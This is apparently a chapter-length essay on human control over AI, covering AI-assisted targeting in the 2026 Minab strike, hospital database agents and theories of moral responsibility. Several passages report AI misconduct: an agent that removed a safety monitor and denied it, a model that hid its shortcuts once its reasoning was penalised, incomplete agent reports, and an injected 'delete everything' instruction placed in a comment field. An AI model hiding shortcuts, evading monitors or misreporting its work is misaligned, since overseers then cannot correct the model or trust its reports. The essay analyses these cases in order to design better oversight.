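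People caught the error, but only when aircraft were already in the air, so the episode is at best a partial success for human control. One catch also doesn't show how many errors such checks miss, and Schuler cites CNN's finding that the military and the intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying what AI generates.

### What is known about the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

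The most detailed account of the causes is a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. According to a summary by Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the officials described flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline overstates this account, because the Pentagon has published no such finding and the officials named several causes. A Russian-language summary of the same investigation by Калинин (2026), *Провал разведки и технологий*, lists old data and satellite images alongside Maven. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

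Much less is known about who approved the target. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but the operation took place long after he retired. Even if someone approved the target, the public doesn't know how long that person had to decide, which images were in the file or whether anyone knew how old they were.

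President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved, but delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays CNN's reporting. As of September, the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The Pentagon had still not published the inquiry on 23 October.

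The public evidence fits two explanations. Maven may have misread good data, or it may have handled bad data correctly, in which case a human analyst with the same database could have chosen the same building. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because a more accurate model would not correct an out-of-date record. AI could still be partly to blame in the second case. According to Erfan, the software was doing work that had previously taken analysts hours, and an analyst might have used some of that time to look for a newer image.

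### Better command or weaker judgment

Officials argue that the US must adopt AI in command to keep pace, because it may one day have to fight China or another opponent whose forces use AI to act first. Software also applies the same criteria to every file and doesn't get tired. It can search far more material than a staff can read, so it may find the one recent photograph that shows a playground.

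The last argument is the best of the three, and the Minab strike supports it as much as it supports the critics' case. The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command responded to the strike by tightening its targeting procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence. This could work well if the verifying software draws on newer images and separate records, but if it uses the same database as the software that proposes targets, it will tend to confirm errors in that database.

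Consistency has a similar drawback, because a consistent system that misreads one kind of building will misread it everywhere. Speed is valuable when a missile is coming, but a building will still be there in an hour, and the hurry to approve an attack on it usually comes from the campaign's timetable.

Critics are more worried about how AI affects the people who use it. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton research in which users of language models spent less and less time checking results or using their own judgment, and relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". Defense One also quotes a warning that AI can discourage experienced analysts from following the hunches that help them recognise rare exceptions. A school in a building that an old record lists as military would be such an exception.

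This research is not direct evidence about targeting cells, whose members are trained and know that mistakes can kill. But many practitioners share the worry. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval might not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A Ukrainian drone developer saw the Minab school strike as an example of a familiar danger in semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*).

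Exercises could show who is right about a particular unit. Trainers would plant outdated records among real ones, vary the number of proposals per hour, and count how many bad targets the staff caught with and without AI. If staff caught more with AI at every speed, the result would weaken the critics' case. If they caught more with AI at ten proposals an hour but fewer at a hundred, the unit would know that the rate at which AI stops helping lies somewhere in between.

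### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the directive, weapons with autonomous functions must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...".

The word "appropriate" is flexible, and American officials have explained that the right level of human judgment depends on the weapon, the task and the setting. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon that then selects its own targets, much as Auto GCAS pilots accept the fly-up before they take off. This flexibility is reasonable for missile defence, where requiring separate approval for each shot could get the crew killed. It also makes the requirement hard to enforce,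 because almost any arrangement involves some human judgment at some point.

The procedural requirements are firmer. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Most such weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they defend bases or ships against attacks that leave very little time to respond, a description that fits the Patriot.

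The directive has little bearing on either of the 2026 incidents. It concerns weapons, and the analyst's chatbot was not part of a weapon. Maven recommends targets to people, and a Tomahawk flies to a place people have chosen. In both cases, an officer who read a false report and believed it could formally meet the requirement for judgment.

The Pentagon also has broader AI principles, which require systems to be traceable, reliable and governable and make personnel responsible for exercising appropriate judgment. Schuler reports that the Pentagon has kept these principles while moving much faster. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy for an "AI-first" force, with AI supporting decisions from planning campaigns to executing strikes. If the number of proposals grows but the number of approvers doesn't, approvers have less time for each proposal and can end up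 exercising less judgment under the same written policy.

### Limits on where, when and against what

People can keep more control over the decision by limiting in advance what the machine may do. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen and colleagues, 2023) calls reusable arrangements of this kind team design patterns, and treats control as something that several people exercise before and during an operation. The table lists some simple patterns for military use, with a likely weakness of each.

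| Pattern | What the machine may do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Target list | Attack only targets that people have selected | The list is out of date |
| Area and time window | Search one area for a set number of minutes | Civilians enter the area |
| Target type | Attack only certain objects, such as incoming missiles | A friendly aircraft resembles one |
| Handback | Continue until conditions change, then ask a person | The machine doesn't detect the change |
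| Right to object | Delay a strike that people have ordered, but never start one | False alarms teach people to override it |

Limits on area and time reduce the number of things a weapon can mistake for a target. Suppose a weapon searches for missile launchers and wrongly identifies 1% of the civilian lorries it sees. If three lorries pass through each square kilometre every hour, a two-hour search of ten square kilometres will encounter 60 of them, and the chance of at least one false match is about 45%. If the same software searches two square kilometres for 15 minutes, it will encounter one or two lorries, and the chance falls to about 1.5%. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to complete their attacks within the time and area that commanders intended, and otherwise to stop or ask an operator.

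The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, proposed similar limits in 2021, along with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban is easier to verify than a requirement for good judgment, because inspectors can examine what a weapon's software recognises.

None of these limits would have helped at Minab if the school was already on an approved list. A suitable pattern for that case would put an expiry date on every record, so that the software could not propose a building until someone had looked at a recent image of it. This would slow the campaign, and commanders would presumably ask for exceptions, but each exception would at least name the person who had accepted the risk.

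### The decision in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up a text. The governments did not decide whether the text would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

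The drafters will have to define what they are regulating. If the rules cover only weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, a state could comply by having an officer approve 1,000 proposals an hour. The rules would be stronger if they also required states to show that approvers have enough time and separate evidence to judge each proposal. States would find this requirement harder to verify in one another's forces, because it depends on staffing and secret databases, but each could apply it to its own.

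### The developer's authority

So far the people with authority have all been soldiers or officials. The company that makes the software also has some authority, because it can set terms of use and train a model to refuse certain tasks.

US Central Command used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles during the strikes on Iran, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Olson's *Claude AI helped bomb Iran. But how exactly?* This is not evidence that Claude had anything to do with the school. Hours before the strikes, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, but his authority did not give him immediate control over the software, because it was so embedded in the Pentagon's systems that removing it would take months.

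The order came after Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) describes the litigation in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web,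 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government has a serious point. Voters can remove a president but not a company's board, and a commander needs to know that a model will not refuse a lawful order during an operation. But the developer may know better than any commander which tasks its model does badly, and may ban the model's use in autonomous weapons for reasons of reliability as well as ethics.

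The military can read a contract before an operation and plan around it, but if a model were trained to refuse a task and nobody expected it, the operator would discover the refusal during the operation, when it is hardest to work around, much as MCAS surprised the Lion Air crew. A developer that builds in limits should disclose and demonstrate them before anyone depends on the model.

A contract can restrict how the military uses a company's model, but the company may be unable to see that use on classified networks. It would then have authority to forbid a use but no control over whether it happens. Under the rule of proportion, a developer that can neither limit nor observe what the military does with its model bears little responsibility for the choice of a particular target, though it remains responsible for faults it could have found and for what it told the buyer. A developer that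 keeps the power to block some uses shares responsibility for the uses it knowingly allows.

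## Language-model agents: delegated authority and reported reasoning

A hospital that uses an AI agent accepts the limits that the developer trained into the model and adds its own. Suppose a pharmacist asks such an agent to "clean up the duplicates in the medication database and bring it up to date". Doctors order drugs through software that takes names, strengths and dose limits from this database. The agent can read and change the entries and run tests, and it writes a report at the end. It may make hundreds of changes, and the pharmacist will probably look at only a few.

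### Where the agent's authority comes from

| Source | Who sets it | In the hospital | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's rules | The company that trained the model | Don't evade monitoring | The model's training |
| Deployment instructions | The hospital, or the firm that built the agent for it | Change dose limits only if a second pharmacist agrees | The model's compliance |
| The request | The pharmacist | Clean up the duplicates | The model's compliance |
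| Tool permissions | The database administrator | Read everything, but write only to a test copy | The database software |

Confusingly, OpenAI calls the business in the second row the developer and Anthropic calls it the operator, although the person who works with the machine here is the pharmacist.

The first three sources limit the agent only as far as the model complies. When OpenAI tested its models against its own published rules, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The tests also covered tone and personality, so the remaining 13% isn't the rate at which the model disobeys people. Still, an 87% compliance rate is a good reason not to rely on written instructions alone to protect a medication database.

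Tool permissions limit what an agent can change, even if it misunderstands its instructions. An agent that can write only to a test copy cannot change the live database. If the administrator gives it a password for everything, it can do far more than it is authorized to do. For its long-running agents, OpenAI combines sandboxing (closing off the environment an agent can affect) with automatic review and a separate identity for each agent. A separate identity is useful in a hospital too, because if the agent logs in as the pharmacist, the database will record the agent's changes as the pharmacist's.

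However, permission to edit an entry usually covers both correcting a spelling and multiplying a dose limit by ten, so the hospital also needs written instructions.

### Whose instructions prevail

OpenAI publishes its rules for GPT models in the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

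OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Then come OpenAI's system-level instructions, the developer's instructions, the user's, and finally guidelines, which context by itself can override. At the same level, a later instruction replaces an earlier one. If two root principles conflict, the model should default to inaction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with its predecessor and found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

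Text that the agent reads through a tool has no authority by default. If someone types "delete everything from this supplier" into a comment field, the agent should treat the comment as data. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an exception from October 2025, under which a model may give implicit authority to a relevant tool output if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. A reasonable case would be an instruction in a database message to make a backup before any merger.

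*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) also generally gives Anthropic more trust than the business deploying Claude, and that business more trust than the user, but the ranking is not strict. Claude should treat the business roughly as an employee treats a reasonably trusted employer, following sensible instructions even when no reason is given. Users keep some protections that the business cannot remove. For example, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere.

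| | Model Spec, October 2026 | Claude's constitution, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When to ask | The request is ambiguous, or the person might not endorse it on reflection | The request is genuinely ambiguous, or the next action could be destructive |
| How to object | Point out overlooked consequences, then leave the choice to the person | Raise concerns through legitimate channels |
| When to decline | A higher-ranking rule forbids the request | Also when Claude judges the request sufficiently unethical |
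| Discretion | Work out what people intend, without substituting the model's judgment for theirs | Weigh the considerations as a whole, within a few absolute limits |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants its model to resist being stopped. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a new section of OpenAI's Model Spec requires the model to stay correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. Anthropic gives similar requirements priority over Claude's other values. Claude may refuse to take part in a task, but it should not lie or sabotage the work to get its way.

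Mowshowitz sees the Model Spec as a set of rules for action and Claude's constitution as an attempt to shape character. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue this goal autonomously. Anthropic wants Claude to care about the good of the world, though it asks Claude to keep a strong preference for conventional behaviour.

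Suppose the hospital's managers tell the agent to list the more expensive of two equally good drugs first. An agent built on GPT would check for a higher-ranking rule against this. If it found none, it could mention the cost to patients and comply. Claude could also consider whether the instruction was unethical enough to refuse. It would probably comply too, since hospitals can have ordinary reasons for preferring a supplier, but the managers would find its answer harder to predict.

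Predictability helps a hospital plan around an agent's refusals, but judgment is more valuable when no rule covers a situation. The companies differ less on this than their philosophies suggest. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also calls for good judgment in situations that instructions don't explicitly address. Both documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match the Spec. A hospital should therefore test how an agent handles conflicting instructions before giving it access to the database.

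### What a vague request leaves open

Two entries in the database are called "morphine oral solution". One is for a solution with 10 mg of morphine per 5 ml, and the other is for a solution with 100 mg per 5 ml. An agent that compares only names would treat them as duplicates. If it merged them and kept the wrong strength, a patient could receive ten times the intended dose.

The pharmacist's request does not rule this out. It also leaves several other choices to the agent.

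| Choice | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a duplicate | Same drug, form and strength | Same name |
| Which entry to keep | The newest | The one doctors use most |
| What happens to the other | Archive it | Delete it |
| Existing prescriptions | Leave them alone | Move them to the entry that remains |
| What "up to date" covers | Names | Names and dose limits |

Five choices with two readings each allow 32 results from the same sentence. The pharmacist may have had one of these results in mind, or may never have thought about most of the choices. An agent that starts work without asking makes all five decisions, although nobody meant to delegate them. In OpenAI's example of a misunderstood task, a user asks for a tidier desktop and loses every file on it.

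OpenAI added two principles for such cases in September 2025. The first allows the agent to act only within an explicit or implicit agreement on permitted actions, subgoals and costs, like a consultant's scope of work. The second requires the agent to prefer reversible actions and to minimise and disclose irreversible ones. An agent following both would archive the old entries and leave the dose limits alone unless the pharmacist agreed to further changes.

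In the October 2026 version, the second principle moved from root level to user level, so a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an assessment from Anthropic's Opus model that it makes no practical difference. A related root-level rule requires GPT to treat side effects as real even when the task looks like a simulation or test, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. This is a sensible precaution for databases, because a test copy can look identical to the live version.

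The agent could ask about all five choices, and about dozens of smaller ones. Mirsky and colleagues describe this dilemma for a personal assistant that reorganises someone's week. The assistant is useless if it asks for confirmation too often, but if it asks too rarely, it may cancel a meeting the user cared about. One approach from research on communication between agents is to weigh the value of an answer against the disruption caused by asking.

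The question the agent is least sure about is not always the most important one to ask. The agent might have a 40% chance of being wrong about whether the pharmacist wants drug names in capitals, but this would take a minute to fix. It is much more important to ask about the morphine, even if the agent has only a 2% chance of being wrong about it. A good question would also include the evidence: "These nine pairs have the same name but different strengths. Should I keep them separate?"

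### Approving a plan and carrying it out

Suppose that after a first pass the agent proposes 212 mergers and 38 name changes. If the pharmacist spent 20 seconds on each, checking them all would take 83 minutes, and the later ones would probably get less attention than the earlier ones. If the agent instead separated the nine pairs with different strengths, the pharmacist could spend two minutes on each pair and ten minutes on a sample of the rest. That would take 28 minutes, most of it spent on the pairs where a mistake could hurt someone.

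But sorting the mergers gives the agent a good deal of influence, as listing the routes did for the drone's software. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) calls human approval substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually overrule or escalate the recommendation. By this standard, the pharmacist needs access to the original entries and a way to search the 203 mergers the agent classed as safe.

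Approval should also apply to a specific list of changes. If a colleague adds a new morphine product after the pharmacist approves the plan, "merge all duplicates" may now cover an entry the pharmacist has never seen. The agent should stop at any change that isn't on the list. The hospital can enforce this by having the database reject changes without a matching approval.

Large tasks may involve several agents, which makes approvals harder to track. Under Claude's constitution, if another agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved the action, and should check consequential approvals against other information. The new Model Spec likewise bars GPT from getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or doing it indirectly. Without rules like these, the database agent could get permission to change dose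 limits from a scheduling agent that had no authority to grant it.

Once the pharmacist has approved the list, the agent should make a backup, apply the changes to the test copy and let the hospital run sample orders on that copy. It should change the live database only after these tests, preferably in small batches that staff can reverse.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether it helps users to take part in an agent's planning and execution. In the study, 248 people worked with a language-model agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, paying a credit card bill and planning an itinerary. The agent first wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers varied how much the users were involved in each stage.

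Users who took part could fix flawed plans and correct errors during execution, which improved the results. But taking part did not make them better at judging when to trust the outcome. He et al. suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Taking part also took a lot of mental effort and made users less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks users made the plan worse.

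These results suggest that people can improve an agent's plan but may still be unable to tell whether the finished work is right. The tasks were simulated, with no risk to anyone's health, so a pharmacist doing real work might take more care and would know more than the participants. Agents have also improved a great deal since the experiment. When a plan is better, users have fewer mistakes to fix and more good steps they could make worse. This fits the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that people tend to reduce accuracy when the AI is better than they are.

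### How people supervise agents in practice

Laboratory studies can't show what people do after months with the same agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) therefore analysed real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's software-writing agent, and requests that businesses sent to Anthropic's models. Claude Code users can approve each action or have all actions approved automatically. They can also interrupt the agent during a turn (its work between one user message and the next).

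| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens, so they have less reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. In effect, users move from an approval rule towards a veto rule as they gain experience.

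The study did not establish what the interruptions catch, so it is unclear whether this is better supervision. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the change may also arise because people who dislike the agent stop using it before they become experienced. Manual approval is also the default setting, and some new users may not have changed it yet.

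Claude Code asked for clarification more often on harder tasks. On the most complex ones, it stopped to ask more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Of all its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% to get approval before acting. An agent that asks more when the work is harder gives its user a larger part in the decisions, and may do so before the user has noticed a problem.

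But like any trigger that depends on the model's confidence, this one won't prompt a question if Claude classifies the two morphine entries as obvious duplicates. Anthropic could not tell whether Claude paused at the right moments, so how often Claude asks questions is weak evidence that it asks the right ones.

In requests from businesses, people appeared to be involved in 87% of the actions that agents took towards the simplest goals, but 67% of those towards complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes approving each step impractical. Anthropic estimated these figures by having Claude classify the records, and the company could not see everything that happened outside its own systems, such as a later review by staff.

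Nearly half of the agent activity in the study was software engineering, where users can often run the program immediately and undo a bad change. A pharmacist who supervised an agent the same way could miss an error. A wrong dose limit may do no visible harm until a doctor orders the drug weeks later, when nobody is watching the agent anymore.

### What the report leaves out

Suppose the pharmacist lets the agent finish without sorting the changes, and receives this report: "Merged 212 duplicates and updated 38 names. All tests passed." Every word could be true even if nine of the merges combined different strengths. The report makes the work sound finished and gives the pharmacist no reason to check those nine.

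A cautious pharmacist might check 20 mergers at random, but there is about a 40% chance that the sample would include none of the nine. Searching the database for every merger in which the strengths differed would find them all. To think of that search, however, the pharmacist would need to know that the agent matched entries by name, which isn't in the report.

A more useful report would list the choices the request left open and how the agent settled them. It would also identify the changes that are hard to reverse, the checks the agent skipped and the cases where it was unsure. If it states that all tests passed, it should also state who wrote them and what they checked. Tests written by the agent may have checked only that each remaining name was unique, and an agent that misunderstood the task would probably write tests with the same misunderstanding.

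The agent has a large influence on the review of its own work because it summarises its actions for the person who has to approve them. This influence does not require any intention to mislead, since a summary of 250 changes has to leave out almost everything. The hospital can reduce it by fixing the summary's format in advance and having the database, rather than the agent, generate the list of changes.

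### Stated reasoning and instrument readings

Many agents also write out their reasoning as they work. The pharmacist could read it to find out how the agent identified duplicates, but it is a very different kind of evidence from the altimeter reading a pilot uses to find out how high the aircraft is.

A pressure altimeter responds to air pressure, so its reading changes when the aircraft climbs or descends. Engineers can calibrate it against known pressures, measure its errors and learn how it fails. It can still be wrong, as the airspeed probes on Air France flight 447 were, but a second instrument with a separate sensor can reveal the fault.

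An agent's stated reasoning has no such fixed connection to the process that produced its actions. The model whose work is in doubt also writes the account of it, and training rewards certain kinds of text, which can affect what the model includes. Mirsky and colleagues note that a model's step-by-step reasoning can leave out factors that influenced its answer. Asking the model to explain itself again is a poor substitute for a second instrument, because both accounts may leave out the same factors.

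Researchers can test for omissions by changing one detail of the task. For example, they might run the agent with and without a database note suggesting that two records are duplicates. If the note changes the decision but never appears in the reported reasoning, that reasoning is incomplete. A hospital could run a few such tests itself, but not for every decision.

Often the pharmacist can't read the full reasoning anyway. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI says that some models produce a hidden chain of thought, which users and developers see at most as a summary. It says this is because the hidden text may contain content that breaks its rules and because competitors could benefit from it. The pharmacist may therefore be reading a summary of an account that was already incomplete.

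Training can make the omissions worse. Google (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In this kind of training, the model attempts many tasks, and behaviour that scores highly becomes more common. If an attempt loses points for discussing a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it, but only the first improves the work. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts that the model discussed would have seen a 61% improvement.

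Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The policy is sound, but it doesn't make the reasoning complete, because the model was already taking some shortcuts silently at the lower figure of 11.2%. The account concerns one training run, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models, but any company that rewards reasoning for looking acceptable gives its model the same incentive.

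Stated reasoning is still worth reading, because an admission is informative. If the agent wrote that it had matched entries by name to save time, the pharmacist would know what to check. The absence of an admission is much weaker evidence. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut in 10% of its tasks and mentions half of those shortcuts. When it mentions no shortcut, there is about a 5% chance that it took one. If the hospital also runs a test that catches 95% of shortcuts, whether or not the agent mentions them, and the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.3%.

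### Checking the work as well as the explanation

The hospital therefore needs evidence that the agent did not write. The table shows what each kind can reveal about the medication database.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning | Its interpretation of "duplicate", if it states it | Anything it leaves out |
| The database log | Which entries changed, when and under whose identity | Why they changed, and whether the change was right |
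| Tests written by hospital staff | Whether a 10 mg morphine order still produces 10 mg | Errors nobody thought to test for |
| Results in use | Unusual doses, or calls from wards about missing drugs | Rare errors, and any harm it is too late to prevent |

Logs are the closest to instrument readings, provided the agent cannot edit them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). In such a case, a log stored out of the agent's reach is far better evidence than the agent's own account of what it did.

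A log of 250 changed entries can be as hard to interpret as a pilot's raw sensor data, but the agent's explanation can help the pharmacist find the important ones. The pharmacist could first read the explanation to find the rule the agent reports having followed, then search the log for changes that break it. If the agent reports that it merged only entries with identical strengths, the pharmacist can check this with a single search for merged entries with different strengths.

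Staff should write some of the tests before the agent starts, while they are still thinking about what could harm a patient rather than what the agent has done. For the morphine entries, they could place a dozen sample orders and check that the dose, volume and warnings are the same as before. They could also add to the test copy a few pairs of entries that look alike but differ in strength. If the agent merged one of these pairs, it would fail the test before it reached the live database, however convincing its reasoning.

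Checking takes time, and a hospital that checked every change thoroughly would gain little from using an agent. How closely staff check a change should depend on how much harm an error could do and how easily they could reverse it. Corrected spellings need little more than a backup. For changes to strengths and dose limits, a pharmacist should compare the old and new values directly, and the hospital should pay for that time as part of the cost of using the agent.

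## Moral responsibility and blame in mixed teams

Suppose the hospital's agent merges the two morphine entries after all, and a patient receives ten times the intended dose. The pharmacist approved the changes, the hospital bought the agent and another company trained the model, but none of them wanted this merger or knew of it. An analyst could use the entropy measure to estimate the pharmacist's share in such decisions, but the estimate would not settle whether the pharmacist, or anyone else, deserves blame for this merger.

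### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that nobody can fairly take the blame for some of the harm that machines cause. The argument concerns machines that go on learning while people use them. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between different actions.
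2. The makers of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do once it has adapted to its surroundings.
3. Its operators often cannot supervise it, because it has better information than they do or works too fast.
4. Some harms therefore occur that nobody had enough knowledge and control to answer for.
5. Holding someone responsible for these harms anyway would be unjust.

With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer specifies how it will behave, and people who use it as specified take on responsibility along with control. In Matthias's example, someone who burns a house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Learning machines disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for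 half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the average waiting time will approach the best possible, but the system has to make mistakes to get there, and nobody can predict which ones.

The argument applies even if a language model doesn't learn after deployment. Its developers can't work out from its parameters what it will do with every database it might be given, so they could not have predicted the morphine merger either.

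The weakest step in Matthias's argument is the inference that manufacturers aren't responsible for behaviour they can't predict. Drunk drivers can't predict whom they will hit, or whether they will hit anyone, but they know they are creating a risk. Matthias considers statistical knowledge of this kind and rejects it because knowing how well 97% of lifts perform is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but a manufacturer that knowingly sells a risky product is responsible for the risk even without such a guarantee.

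The most common reply is that people are responsible for choosing to deploy the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin. Matthias partly concedes the point, noting that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning. In the hospital, the managers who bought the agent would be responsible for finding out how often it merges the wrong drugs and deciding what protection the patients needed.

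If they did this well and a patient was harmed anyway, perhaps nobody is to blame. Matthias accepts this result for ordinary accidents. When a remotely controlled Mars rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, society bears the loss and nobody is at fault. So blameless accidents aren't unique to learning machines. The danger is that they may become common, and that companies will describe avoidable failures as blameless accidents.

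Another reply is that the gap is several gaps. Philosophers now distinguish between having nobody who is culpable, nobody who can explain to the victims or the public what happened, and nobody who knows it is their job to prevent the harm. Better explanations could help the hospital answer the patient's family even if they revealed nobody to blame.

Some philosophers go further and argue that a machine has no right to act on its own, so the people who let it act accept responsibility beforehand. This would close the gap by definition, but it could be very unfair to the pharmacist, who may have had no say in buying the agent. The argument is more convincing when applied to managers and manufacturers than to the people they tell to use the machine.

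### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want designers to prevent the gap. They start from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which many governments called for "meaningful human control" without defining it. They intend their account to cover other machines too, such as self-driving cars.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of ordinary human action. In this theory, people are responsible for what they do if the process behind their action responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see that a person in the street needs help and still be unable to go outside. The fear comes from their own mind, but it doesn't respond to reasons, so it excuses them for not helping. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process by which people act, and set two conditions.

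The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. It covers what the system would do in other circumstances as well as what it did. In one of their examples, an image classifier tells wolves from huskies very accurately, but only because most of the wolves in its pictures are standing in snow. It would call a husky in the snow a wolf. The hospital's agent made a similar mistake by comparing names. Comparing names works for most pairs, so nobody could have told from a good record that the agent was tracking the spelling.

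The tracing condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do, and to know that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be present when the harm occurs. We blame a drunk driver for the earlier decision to drink, even if the driver could no longer make decisions by the time of the crash. Pilots have a duty to check before a flight that their aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do. If they could not have discovered a problem, responsibility may trace back to the engineers, who have a duty to make these checks possible.

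People can meet these conditions for control without being able to touch the machine. The F-16's ground-collision system acts when the pilot is unconscious, but it tracks the pilot's wish to survive, and both its engineers and its pilots understand what it will do. The Lion Air pilots were awake with their hands on the controls, but MCAS pushed the nose down when nobody involved had any reason to want that, and the pilots did not know the system existed.

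One limitation of the account is that a system could be under meaningful human control while its operator had almost no part in the decision. Tracking doesn't require the system to respond to the operator's reasons, because the relevant reasons may be those of a designer or lawmaker. Tracing requires only one person with the right understanding, who might work for the manufacturer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also acknowledge that a system under meaningful human control could serve bad ends.

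### From philosophy to design

A group of engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers later turned tracking and tracing into four properties that designers can work towards. The table applies these properties to one of the group's examples, software that assesses job applicants. The failures in the table are invented.

| Property | In hiring | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| The system has explicit limits on where it can and ought to operate | The employer lists the jobs and qualities the software may assess | Software built for warehouse jobs ranks nurses |
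| People and software have compatible pictures of the task | Both use the same meaning of "teamwork" | The software counts eye contact as teamwork |
| Responsibility stays within authority, and authority within ability | The manager has the time, evidence and permission to reject a recommendation | The manager signs the list after the offers have gone out |
| The software's actions link to people who know they are responsible | Whoever set the pass mark knows that its effects are their responsibility | Nobody can find out who set it |

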